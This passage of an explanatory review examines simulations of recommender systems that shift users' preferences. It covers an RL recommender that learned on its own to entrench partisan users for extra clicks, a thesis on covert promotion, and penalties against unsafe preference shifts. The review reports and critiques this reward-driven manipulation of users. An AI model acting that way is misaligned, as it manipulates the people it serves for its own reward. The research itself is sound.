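Opposing posts entrench the simulated users. Each right-wing post multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Left-wing posts raise a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist user never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

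The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and improves the estimates through trial and error. The researchers chose a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, so that if the recommender didn't tamper, it would mean that tampering didn't increase its reward.

The system learned to tamper with all four partisans. For a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed the centrist mostly centrist posts. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training.

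Strictly, the definition of exploitation requires retraining the system in a world where posts don't change anyone, but the experiment compares it with a random recommender and a simple rival policy instead. The gap is small, because a system trained in that world would gain nothing by following successful left-wing posts with a run of unpopular right-wing ones.

The size of the entrenchment factor matters more. Suppose the system already knows it has the strong left user. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the factor is always 1.1, seven right-wing posts bring 0.7 clicks and raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to the maximum of 0.75, so the other 23 posts bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. If the factor is 1.02, one right-wing post followed by 29 left-wing ones brings 0.1 + 29 × 0.408, or about 11.9 clicks. Tampering then loses clicks and the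 best policy is to leave the user alone, although the diagram is the same in both cases.

A different rule would lead to a different strategy. Under mere exposure, showing right-wing posts to a left-wing user would make the user like them more, so the second phase would undermine the third.

Even in this simulation, tampering earned only modestly more reward than the rival policy, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system converged on tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. But the rival's random phase included some opposing posts, so part of its success may have come from accidentally entrenching people.

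The published plots show which posts the system chose and how many clicks it earned, but not how far each user's preferences moved. So the experiment is good evidence that a system can learn to act on an incentive to change people. The size of the change would depend on a factor the researchers picked, and they acknowledge that the study is weaker evidence of how tampering would appear in practice.

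### Bots, deceivers and owners

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, considers a platform whose owner wants to steer people, whereas the system in the previous experiment learned its strategy without anyone asking for it. Users' opinions can move towards some content and away from other content. Sparr compares a random recommender and a baseline with three others: one designed to avoid manipulation, one to polarise users and one to depolarise them. Sparr aims to show that deliberate steering is feasible, not that any platform does it.

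Other models have no recommender. *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross and colleagues, 2019) simulates a social network where people fall silent if their opinion seems to be in the minority. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2–4% of participants could be enough to change which opinion prevailed in two out of three cases. The bots change what people are willing to say, but people's private opinions can stay the same. In *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp and colleagues, 2018), agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and some of them can deceive others. A small number of deceivers can disrupt cooperation, though their survival depends on how much deceiving reduces their payoff.

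The table sets these models beside the recommender simulations.

| Study | Who or what does the influencing | Account of manipulation stated | What the study records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Bots | None; bots count as manipulative actors | Opinions people express |
| Kopp and colleagues | Deceivers | Deception, defined through information theory | Cooperation and the survival of deceivers |
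| Jiang and colleagues | A learning system | None | Interest in each item, and items shown |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | A learning system | None | The system's estimate of tastes, and items shown |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | A learning system | Influence as a means to engagement | Posts shown and clicks |
| Zhu and colleagues | A learning system | Preference change that raises revenue | Clicks, favourites and changes in ranking |
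| Bougie and Watanabe | A recommender restricted to two genres | None | Ratings by genre |
| Yang and colleagues | A learning system | None | Items shown |
| Sparr | The platform's owner | Deliberate steering of beliefs | Beliefs, clicks and users who leave |
| Mondragón Briseño | A recommender with hidden intentions | Covert influence | Tallies of books |

Most of these studies model influence, and those that call it manipulation usually do so because of what the influencer gains or intends. Only Mondragón Briseño starts from the account of manipulation as covert influence. The other recommender simulations in the table don't vary whether users can tell that someone is trying to influence them.

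These studies also leave out Klenk's indifference view, because none compares its recommender with one built to help users judge what they would enjoy.

None of the recommender simulations varies pressure either, such as repeated notifications or an exit that is hard to find. The language-model simulators would be a convenient place to start. SimUSER's users already estimate how tired they are before deciding whether to leave, so a researcher could add reminders to come back and record which users give in. Researchers could also use SimUSER to test trickery. When Bougie and Watanabe added a random negative comment to each film, the share of films that users watched under one recommender fell from 46% to 41%, while a positive comment raised it only to 47%. A further experiment could make some of the comments false.

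There is some human evidence on covertness. In the experiment with invented products that Curmei and colleagues describe, each exposure added about 0.2 points to people's ratings, but only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. These figures may not carry over to covert influence, because noticing that a product is unfamiliar differs from noticing an attempt at influence. Still, a modeller could give artificial readers a larger $\gamma$ for influence they don't notice than for influence they do, and see how much the results depend on the difference.

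## A simulation built on the covert influence account

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mondragón Briseño tried to find out how much covert influence changes people's preferences, compared with open influence and with none. Sparr had already simulated a platform owner who steers users, but did not make covertness part of the definition of manipulation. Mondragón Briseño's thesis starts from the covert influence account, although its supervisor, Michael Klenk, rejects that account. Mondragón Briseño accepts that the account leaves out some clear cases of manipulation, but thinks it suits recommenders because users see a list without seeing what produced it.

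The manipulators in this simulation are the platform's owners, who deliberately build a hidden aim into the ranking. Treating the owners as the manipulators avoids the question of whether software can have intentions.

### Turning the account into a program

To simulate covert influence, Mondragón Briseño requires that a factor users don't know about affects most of their recommendations, and that the display favours that factor. A hidden priority for thrillers meets both requirements. The program normally ranks books by how closely their genres match a reader's past reading, but when the priority is switched on, it ranks thrillers above all other books. Each artificial reader has a marker, "ignorant", which is true if the reader doesn't know about the priority.

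The thesis treats harm as a change in preferences, which the program measures by comparing the genres in a reader's history at the start and end. According to the thesis, a reader who picks a thriller believing it matches her taste has lost some control over the choice, which then affects what she sees next. But manipulation doesn't require this harm, because Mondragón Briseño counts exposure to the hidden priority as manipulation even if the reader never picks a thriller.

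### 150 readers over 500 days

The readers and books come from McAuley Lab's *Goodreads Datasets*, a collection of public shelves from Goodreads, a website where people catalogue and review books. The lab gathered the data in late 2017, and it covers 2.36 million books and 876,145 users. Mondragón Briseño drew 150 users, 50 each of casual readers (up to 5 books a year), selective readers (6 to 20) and avid readers (21 to 50). Their histories contained 3,387 different books, which were the only books on the simulated site.

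Each step of the simulation is a day. A casual reader has a 0.69% chance of asking for recommendations on any given day, a selective reader 3.47% and an avid reader 9.72%. Over 500 days, that comes to about 3, 17 and 49 books.

A reader who asks gets a list of up to 50 books and picks the one in position $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = k\alpha^{-i}$$

where $\alpha$ is 2 and $k = \alpha - 1 = 1$. The first book has a 50% chance, the second 25%, and the tenth only 0.1%. If the list includes books the reader already has, the program removes them and scales up the other chances. The rule comes from earlier simulations by J. Zhang and colleagues and from a study of how bestseller rankings affect app sales. All 150 readers follow it, the common practice that Ungruh and colleagues question.

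Each reader's "preference" is a tally with 16 entries, one for each genre. When a reader picks a book, the program adds 1 to the entry for every genre the book belongs to. The score is the cosine change between a reader's first and last tallies, averaged over all readers and 20 runs.

| Condition | Thrillers first? | Readers unaware | Social influence | Average change | Increase over no priority |
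|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | No | All | No | 2.58% | – |
| Covert | Yes | All | No | 9.79% | 279.5% |
| Half aware | Yes | Half | No | 4.01% | 55.4% |
| Half aware, with social influence | Yes | Half | Yes | 3.64% | 41.1% |

Mondragón Briseño concludes that the covert priority changes preferences nearly four times as much as an ordinary recommender does, and that both awareness and social influence counteract it.

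### A list of nothing but thrillers

Mondragón Briseño admits that some effect was almost certain. Readers mostly pick what is at the top, so changing that will change what they read, and it would be circular to present the existence of an effect as a discovery. Mondragón Briseño defends the simulation as a way to measure the effect's *size*, which should be hard to guess because chance plays a part in every choice.

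That distinction is fair, but chance plays little part in the code printed in the thesis. For an ignorant reader, every thriller gets the maximum score of 1, regardless of her history. As long as at least ten unread thrillers remain, she has a 99.9% chance of picking one. A different value of $\alpha$ would mostly affect which thriller she reads. Chance also determines how many books she reads, but that number and her starting tally then almost entirely determine the size of the effect.

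The thrillers all tie at 1, and the program leaves tied books in their stored order, so ignorant readers see much the same thrillers in the same order. The results fit this. In the covert condition, the three most popular thrillers were numbers 205, 218 and 228, which averaged 141, 137 and 130 readers out of 150, respectively. A real shop with a hidden priority would probably still try to find thrillers to suit each customer, or mix a few in among other books, whereas the simulated shop fills its recommendations with much the same thrillers for every ignorant reader.

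A reader's taste plays no part in which book she picks from the list. Someone who has read only poetry picks the first thriller with the same 50% probability as a crime fan. The artificial readers review some books and give lower ratings to those that match their tallies badly, but the ratings don't affect later recommendations. Even if a reader disliked 17 thrillers in a row, the simulation would record each one as a step towards a preference for thrillers.

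The recommender also uses the same tally as its profile of the reader, so the profile is always accurate. This undermines the thesis's explanation for why casual readers changed most. Mondragón Briseño attributes their larger changes to the "cold-start problem", the difficulty of making recommendations for people a system has little data on. But even casual readers' profiles are exact here, and the recommender doesn't use them when promoting thrillers. More likely, the cosine score exaggerates changes in short histories.

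### Awareness by assumption

The program uses the "ignorant" marker only to decide who gets the thrillers first. Aware readers get the ordinary list. Mondragón Briseño compares this to scrolling past the adverts to reach the unpaid results.

The half-aware condition shows only that readers who aren't given a list of thrillers read fewer thrillers, so it can't show that disclosure protects people. The marker's name is all that connects the program to hiding, and renaming it "gets thrillers first" wouldn't change any result.

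To test covertness, the simulation would need a condition where labelled thrillers stay at the top. Aware readers could then have some probability of skipping each labelled book. If that probability were 0, disclosure would have no effect, and if it were 1, the result would be the one in the thesis. Experiments with people would have to determine the true value. Mondragón Briseño acknowledges the problem, noting that people can and will knowingly choose promoted items.

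Awareness may also do more than make people skip things, in ways a true-or-false marker can't represent. *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), a qualitative study, found that users understood recommenders well enough to predict what the systems would do. The researchers suggest that this understanding could change how people interact with a system, and so the feedback it receives. For example, a reader who knows about the thriller priority might avoid clicking on a thriller she wants, for fear of then being shown nothing else.

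### Why 4.01% and not 6.2%

Even if disclosure works as the thesis assumes, the half-aware result looks wrong. Without social influence, the artificial readers don't affect one another, so half of them should change as in the covert condition and half as in the condition with no priority. The average change should then be 0.5 × 9.79% + 0.5 × 2.58%, or about 6.2%, but the reported figure is 4.01%.

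Mondragón Briseño notices that halving the number of ignorant readers did not halve the change, and treats this as an interesting finding. The printed code has no mechanism that could produce it, since the ranking function applies the priority reader by reader. One can instead ask what share of readers would have to receive the thriller list to produce the reported average:

$$\frac{4.01 - 2.58}{9.79 - 2.58} \approx 0.20$$

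That is a fifth of the readers, when it should have been half.

The lists of most-read books suggest the same thing. The top thriller averaged 141 readers when everyone was ignorant, so it should have averaged about 71 when half were. But no book in the half-aware condition averaged more than 69, and the top three were the same general fiction titles that led when there was no priority. Those titles kept 81–83% of their readers, when they should have lost close to half if half the population had been reading thrillers. An unusual split of the 150 readers might explain the low average, but not the missing thriller readers.

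The most likely cause is a mistake in how the program classifies readers as ignorant. This is an inference, because the thesis doesn't print the function that does this, but two separate sets of figures support it. If it is right, the 4.01% figure comes from a population in which about four-fifths of readers were aware. The thesis advises policymakers that informing users about how recommendations work, or encouraging social interaction, can reduce the impact by more than half. With a correct split, making half the readers aware would remove exactly half of the *extra* change, because the program switches the priority off for half of them.

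### Readers who follow one another

In the last condition, each reader follows the five others with the most similar tallies. The average change is slightly lower, at 3.64%, and Mondragón Briseño suggests that social influence counteracts manipulation.

The order of the list offers a simpler explanation. The program puts books that the five followed readers have picked above everything else, including the promoted thrillers. For an ignorant reader, this pushes the thrillers so far down the list that she is unlikely to pick them. If the program had put the thrillers first, much of the protection would presumably have disappeared.

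The same rule also leads people who know about the priority to read thrillers. The thriller that topped the covert condition averaged 106 readers here. At most 75 readers were supposed to be unaware of the priority, so at least 30 aware readers must have picked it, most of them presumably because someone they followed had read it. The promoted book therefore reached more people than in the half-aware condition, where it can't have averaged more than 66 readers, even though the measured change was smaller here.

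In the thesis's preliminary runs with social influence on, there seemed to be more change when half the readers were aware than when none were, which also complicates the idea of a countermeasure. The difference between 4.01% and 3.64% comes from one sample of 150 people and has no margin of error, so it is a weak basis for encouraging platforms to add social features.

### How large is 9.79%?

Before the main experiment, Mondragón Briseño tried 27 priorities: each of the 16 genres, and a random share of the stock, varied from none to all of it in steps of a tenth. Running each priority with and without half the readers aware, and with and without social influence, made 108 settings. According to the thesis, thrillers were chosen partly because they had a considerable effect. That is a sensible way to test whether the program can produce a large change, but the 9.79% result is therefore for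 one of the more effective genres and probably not for a typical one.

The coding of genres also affects the figure. McAuley Lab treats "Mystery, Thriller & Crime" as a single genre group, but the thesis splits it into three entries with identical values, so every thriller counts three times. Suppose a reader of ten poetry collections then reads five thrillers. With a single entry for thrillers, her tally goes from (10, 0) to (10, 5), a change of 10.6%. With three entries, it goes from (10, 0, 0, 0) to (10, 5, 5, 5), a change of 24.4%. Triple counting can't fully explain the large effects, because romance has only one entry and also had one of the largest effects in the preliminary runs.

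Another feature of the coding probably lowers the scores. Goodreads users vote on a book's genres, and the program counts a book towards every genre with at least one vote. One book in the thesis has 14,576 votes each for mystery, thriller and crime, and 88 for romance. Reading it adds as much to the romance entry as to the thriller entry, and raises ten of the 16 entries. When most books count towards many genres, the tallies look more alike than the reading they record. It's hard to say which of these distortions is larger.

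The 9.79% figure also doesn't measure the amount of manipulation, because the thesis counts exposure alone as manipulation. By that definition, the shop manipulated every reader in the covert condition and nobody in the no-priority condition, which the researcher knew before running the program. The score measures the effect on reading, which can vary greatly between people who were manipulated in the same way.

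For example, suppose Marta and a poetry lover each read 17 promoted thrillers, and each thriller adds one to the tally for each of the three crime-related genres only. Marta starts with nine crime novels and a travel memoir, so her tally goes from (9, 9, 9, 1) to (26, 26, 26, 1), a change of less than 0.1%. The poetry lover's goes from (0, 0, 0, 10) to (17, 17, 17, 10), a change of 68%. On the covert influence account, Marta has as much reason to complain as the poetry lover, because the shop hid the same priority from both of them.

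### Validation, and a yardstick for regulators

Mondragón Briseño argues that the model is realistic because its results, all between 0 and 10%, match the findings of Zhu and colleagues. This is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues' Preference Shift compares ranked lists of favourites, while the thesis compares tallies of genres, so the percentages are not necessarily comparable. Almost any model with small effects would also fit a range that starts at zero. A better check would compare the simulated tallies with changes in real people's reading, but the version of the Goodreads data used in the thesis has no dates.

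The thesis nevertheless proposes that policymakers could use the 279.5% increase as a parameter for deciding whether a recommender is influencing its users' preferences. A regulator would run two groups of test accounts and compare how far each group moved. One group would consume items similar to those in its history, and the other would always take the top recommendations.

The percentage is a poor measure, partly because it depends heavily on a small baseline. If the change with no priority had been 2% instead of 2.58%, the same covert result would have been an increase of 390%, and with a baseline of 4% it would have been 145%. The percentage also depends on the scale. A cosine change of 2.58% corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees between the two tallies, and 9.79% to about 26 degrees, so in degrees the covert change is only about 100% larger than the baseline. (These angles are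 approximate, because they were converted from average cosine changes rather than averaged directly.) Neither scale is more correct, so a legal threshold shouldn't depend on which one a researcher chose.

The threshold would also be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others, because it doesn't measure whether the shop told anyone what it was doing. A shop that secretly gave thrillers one place in ten would probably fall well below 279.5%, while one that openly recommended thrillers to poetry readers, with a label on every one, could exceed it.

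The proposed test is more useful than the number. Accounts that always take the top recommendation have no preferences to change, but they would show how far a platform's recommendations move away from an account's history. If they showed that a platform was promoting thrillers, a regulator could check whether the platform had disclosed it. Mondragón Briseño cautions that other platforms may differ from a bookshop, and that the thesis doesn't show recommenders to be inherently manipulative.

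Despite these faults, the basic design is good. Mondragón Briseño names an account of manipulation and explains which parts of the program stand for which parts of the account. The main comparison changes only the priority for thrillers and keeps the same 150 readers and 3,387 books, so within the simulation that priority almost certainly caused the extra change. Many studies that use the word "manipulation" do less. The thesis also prints its main code, which made the problem with the half-aware condition much easier to find.

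### A version for careless influence

Mondragón Briseño suggests that later research could model other accounts, particularly Klenk's careless influence account. On that account, the shop would still be manipulating readers if it labelled the thrillers, because it would still be promoting them without caring whether they gave a reader any reason to want them.

The artificial readers would need to be more complicated. Each would need a hidden level of enjoyment for every book, separate from the record of what she has read, and an expectation of that enjoyment, which could be wrong. The shop would need a way to improve or distort her expectations, such as choosing which description of a book to show her.

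Suppose the shop can advertise a thriller with a plot summary or a lurid teaser. The summary sells the book to 10% of readers, and 80% of those buyers enjoy it. The teaser sells it to 12%, and only half of those buyers enjoy it. A recommender trained on sales will learn to use the teaser. The researcher then swaps the two sales figures, so that the summary sells better, but keeps the enjoyment figures the same and retrains the system. Now it uses the summary. The system followed sales both times, though someone who saw only the second shop might think it was trying to inform its customers. A system trained to help readers judge what they would enjoy would use the summary in both cases.

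The main result would be the difference between the two systems in how often readers' expectations were right. A researcher could still record changes in taste, but those changes wouldn't determine whether the shop was manipulative. The researcher would also need to examine the recommender with no priority, which the thesis treats as the innocent case. It ranks books by their resemblance to a reader's past reading, which is closer to her reasons than a blanket preference for thrillers. But it gives her only an ordered list, and the researcher would have to decide whether that reveals a reason to read any of the books.

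## Attributing the change to one system's design

Suppose a publisher pays the bookshop to promote a fantasy series. To measure how much the promotion changes readers' tastes, a researcher simulates the shop with and without it, keeping the readers, books and recommender the same.

The two runs should also share their random numbers, because a simulated reader's choices depend partly on chance. Someone who happens to pick a dragon novel in the first week may still be reading about dragons in December. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Each reader should have a separate seed for each week, and both runs should use the same seeds, so that Marta has the same luck in both. If all the readers shared one seed and the placement led one of them to make an extra choice, that choice would use up a random number and change the numbers every reader got afterward. The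 researcher should then repeat the comparison with many sets of seeds, in case the first set was unusual.

Switching a feature off may not remove all of its influence. If the recommender learned from last year's sales, which the paid placement had already tilted towards fantasy, it will keep recommending fantasy after the payments stop. A researcher who wants to predict what would happen if the shop refused the money from tomorrow should leave those sales in the training data. Measuring the effect of the payments since they began requires retraining the recommender on sales from a shop that never took them, which a simulation can produce but a real shop can't.

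### Choosing a baseline

To attribute a shift to the whole recommender, the researcher has to put something in its place. Each candidate answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | All change since the start | Tastes would otherwise have stayed the same |
| Random slates | The effect of selecting titles | A random sample of the stock is neutral |
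| Ranking by similarity to past reading | The effect of departing from a reader's history | More of the same is neutral |
| Newest titles first | The effect of ranking by something other than date | What publishers happen to release is neutral |
| No recommender | The effect of having one | The researcher knows how readers would find books without it |
| A rival's system | The effect of using this shop and not the other | The rival is a fair standard |
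| An earlier version | The effect of recent changes | The earlier version was acceptable |

If readers come to like whatever they are shown (the mere exposure effect), random slates pull every reader's taste towards the average book in stock, so they are not a neutral baseline. Ranking by similarity, which Mondragón Briseño's thesis treats as non-manipulative, can strengthen a taste that a reader would otherwise have outgrown. A rival's system is a poor baseline if it shifts preferences in the same way. If two shops both push fantasy, comparing them will make each seem to have almost no effect.

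A baseline with no recommender is probably closest to what critics have in mind. But readers would still find books through friends, reviews and the search box, so the researcher has to simulate those too. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined influence using a policy that does nothing, but they acknowledged that it is hard to say what this policy would be in practice.

The choice of comparison system can change a result several times over. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to the viewing of about two million Netflix users in the United States. In the model, a person's chance of watching a title depends on how well it fits her viewing history, and is higher if the title is recommended to her. The researchers then replaced Netflix's recommender in the model with simpler ones. Engagement, here the chance of watching anything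 on a given day, fell by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% with the most popular titles and by 4% with matrix factorisation, the type of method Netflix used ten years earlier. The estimated effect of Netflix's system on engagement is therefore four times as large when compared with random recommendations as when compared with matrix factorisation.

Whether Netflix's system concentrates viewing on a few titles or spreads it out depends on the baseline. Viewing would be 2.5% less concentrated if recommendations were random and 42.5% more concentrated if Netflix recommended the most popular titles. The system therefore concentrates viewing slightly compared with random recommendations, but spreads it out a great deal compared with recommending the most popular titles.

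Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates of lost engagement are probably too low, because the bonus reflects people's trust in the current recommendations, and people would probably trust random ones less. Simulated readers can also trust random recommendations too much. After a year of random slates, the simulated Marta may still choose from them as if the shop had matched them to her taste.

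### Held-back recommendations and random videos

Platforms can get some baselines from real users. Comparing people who saw a recommendation with people who didn't is misleading, because the system chooses people who are likely to want the item. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that people watch a title recommended to them with the chance that an average person watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap arose because the system chose people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7% was the effect recommending the title would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% arose because the system chose people on whom a recommendation has more effect.

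Withholding some recommendations at random removes the first of these problems. Spotify does this routinely, and *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) used the results to estimate what people would have streamed anyway. Subtracting one streaming rate from the other wouldn't measure a recommendation's effect, because Spotify counts streams for minutes or hours after making a recommendation but for two days after withholding one, since people take longer to find things by themselves. Suppose 10% of people stream an album within an hour of seeing it recommended, and 12% of those who didn't get the recommendation stream it within two days. Subtraction would suggest that the recommendation reduced streaming, but more of the first group may have streamed the album the next day without being counted.

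Vlontzos and colleagues proposed recommending something only if the user was likely to stream it after a recommendation and unlikely to stream it otherwise. In a test on millions of users, this cut the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. The researchers infer that about 93% of the original recommendations led people to things they wouldn't otherwise have found, but this doesn't follow, because they set the cut-offs partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations. A stricter cut-off might have removed more recommendations without reducing this listening.

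Spotify's experiment with held-back recommendations also can't show what people would be like without a recommender, because it removes only one recommendation and leaves the rest of the app running as usual. It can show whether a recommendation led to a stream, but not whether a year of recommendations changed someone's taste in music.

Randomly chosen items provide another partial baseline. For about two weeks in 2022, the Chinese video app Kuaishou occasionally replaced a video in users' feeds with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) published the responses of 27,285 users to 1,186,059 of these replacements in *KuaiRand*, recording 12 signals such as likes and viewing time. Since the recommender didn't choose these videos, a researcher could compare responses to them early and late in the two weeks, much like showing Marta the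 same slate in January and December.

But the users saw an average of only 43 random videos each, compared with about 11,800 ordinary recommendations over a month. The data therefore show how people reacted to an occasional random video in a feed selected by a recommender, not how their tastes would have developed with random videos alone. The sample also leans towards heavy users, because Gao and colleagues dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos.

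A platform can keep a whole earlier system running for comparison. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix froze its recommender for some of 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025, while the others received every update. The updated system increased viewing hours by 0.37% and made viewing 1.2% less concentrated. A before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because titles constantly join and leave the service.

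This is strong evidence about the updates as a group. They included changes to the design of the ranking model, the weight given to different user actions, the rankers for particular parts of the interface and the data used in training, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered. The experiment also measured viewing, and the Spotify test measured listening, so neither measured preferences directly.

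### Predicting the effect of a system nobody has used

A platform might want to predict how a new recommender will change users' preferences before deploying it. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper proposes a way to do this using records of slates and choices from earlier systems. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates how likely each possible set of preferences is. An assumed choice model uses that estimate to predict what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the recorded choices, so it can learn how preferences change from data that doesn't include the preferences themselves.

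For example, suppose the network gives Marta a 70% chance of being mainly a crime reader and a 30% chance of being mainly a fantasy reader. If the choice model predicts that crime readers pick a certain crime novel 90% of the time and fantasy readers 20% of the time, the predicted chance that Marta picks it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If people with histories like hers pick it less often than that, training shifts the estimate towards fantasy.

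The trained network can then be used to simulate a recommender that nobody has used. The new recommender produces a slate, the network predicts Marta's response, and the program draws a choice at random according to the prediction. The program adds the slate and choice to her history and repeats. Averaging over many simulated futures gives an estimate of how her preferences would change.

Marta's preferences may already reflect the old recommender, so a simulation that starts from her current preferences would miss any earlier change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer her original preferences from her later behaviour. They can then simulate what would have happened if she had used a different recommender from the start.

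This improves on the hand-written rules in most earlier simulations, because the preference dynamics come from data. But it still needs past records that resemble the new situation. If the shop has never shown anyone twenty fantasy novels in a row, the network can only extrapolate from other records to predict how people would react.

### Safe shifts and a penalty for leaving them

Carroll and colleagues choose some "safe shifts", meaning preference changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They then flag recommenders that take users far from these shifts, rather than trying to define a bad shift.

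One candidate standard, which the researchers call very crude, is that the user's initial preferences don't change. The other is the natural preference shift, ideally how a user's tastes would develop if she could see the entire catalogue and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so the researchers approximate it with random slates.

They measure the distance from a safe shift by asking how much less the user would have valued the same items under the safe preferences:

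$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chose at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that step, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. Suppose Marta picks a pure fantasy novel when her taste for fantasy is 0.5, and random slates would have left that taste at 0.3. The novel adds 0.2 to the distance from her natural shift. If her taste started at 0.2 in January, the novel adds 0.3 to the distance from her initial preferences.

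The formula counts only what people chose, so it can miss changes in their tastes. If Marta loses her love of poetry because the shop never shows her any, none of her chosen books will contain poetry and the loss adds nothing to $D$. The result can also be negative, unlike a true distance. If she picks a crime novel after her taste for crime has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, the novel contributes −0.2 and cancels some of the increase for fantasy.

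To discourage unsafe shifts, Carroll and colleagues subtract the distances from engagement during training. Let $E$ be the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, $I$ their value under her initial preferences and $N$ their value under her natural shift. Penalising each distance with a weight of one third gives

$$E - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - I) - \tfrac{1}{3}(E - N) = \tfrac{1}{3}(E + I + N)$$

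The penalised recommender therefore gives equal weight to three sets of Marta's preferences: her current ones, the ones she had when she first visited the shop, and the ones she would have developed from seeing random slates. The experiments use equal weights, but a designer could choose others.

### Testing the penalty

In the simulated test, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. An item in the same direction as the preference is worth 1, one at right angles to it is worth 0, and one in the opposite direction is worth −1. Users' preferences start at around 130°.

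The researchers made users at some points on the circle more predictable. If a user's ideal item and an item at right angles to it were equally common on the slate, a user at 80° would pick the ideal item 73% of the time, and a user at 270° would pick it 98% of the time. The user at 270° gets more value from the same slate, so a recommender gains by moving users toward 270°.

A recommender can change the simulated users' preferences because these users adapt to what they expect to see. After each slate of recommendations, they expect future slates to contain more of its most common items, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make those items more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues based this rule on an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

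The myopic and long-horizon recommenders were trained with the same program and settings except for the discount factor, which determines how much future engagement counts. It was 0 for the myopic system and 0.99 per step for the long-horizon one. Both were then trained again with the penalty. Training and scoring had full access to the users' true rules, so that errors in the learned user model would not affect the comparison.

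| Items valued by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing had almost no value by their original preferences. The two systems differed only in their horizon, so the researchers can attribute the difference in results to it. The myopic system wasn't harmless either, since its distance from initial preferences was 5.71 − 1.99 = 3.72, about half the long-horizon system's 7.57.

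The penalty raised the long-horizon system's score under initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21. Its success on the sum is less impressive, because the penalised systems were trained on it. The more useful result is that engagement was 30% lower with the penalty (5.28 against 7.49). Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a business might find it hard to accept.

Although users' preferences still changed under the penalised long-horizon system, it too suited their original preferences better than their current ones, by 6.21 to 5.28. Its distance from the initial preferences was therefore −0.93.

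The researchers repeated the long-horizon tests with the learned user model, as a real platform would have to. Training on simulated users worked well, giving the penalised system a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached with full access. Using the learned model for scoring was less reliable. For the unpenalised system from the table, the estimated score under random-slate preferences was 2.05, but the true score was −1.09. The estimates placed both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones but reversed the order of the two penalised systems, whose true scores were close, although Carroll and colleagues say the ranking was correct.

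### What the test assumed

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. If users had been equally predictable everywhere on the circle, the system would have gained much less by moving them to 270°. The experiment shows that the method can detect and reduce this kind of influence where it exists, but provides little evidence about how common it is.

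The method also assumes that the researcher knows how people choose. In one test the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate choice model, and it still estimated preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. A less accurate model gave worse results. A platform could notice some of these errors, because a bad choice model also predicts choices badly. But because of the identification problem, good predictions don't guarantee that the estimated preferences are right.

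"Natural" is a generous description of the preference shift that random slates produce. In the simulation, random slates moved users towards 80°, where the researchers had put the other point of high predictability. If they had put it at 180°, the natural shift would presumably have gone the other way, and the penalty would have favoured different content. On a real platform, the natural shift would depend partly on what creators uploaded.

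Random slates were also unusually easy to study here, because about 40% of the slates in the training data had exactly the same even mix of content as the random baseline. In the published data from Kuaishou, random videos made up only about 0.4% of what people saw, so a network trained on such records would have to extrapolate much more to predict how people behave with a random feed.

### When two features work together

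Suppose a researcher simulates four versions of the bookshop and scores the average shift in readers' tastes. The shift is 3 with neither a hidden priority for fantasy nor long-horizon training, 10 with the hidden priority alone, 6 with long-horizon training alone, and 18 with both.

The priority alone adds 7, and long-horizon training alone adds 3. If the effects were additive, the shop with both would score 3 + 7 + 3 = 13. It scores 18, and the extra 5 comes from the combination. Perhaps the priority introduces readers to fantasy, and the long-horizon system then learns to fill the rest of the slate with sequels.

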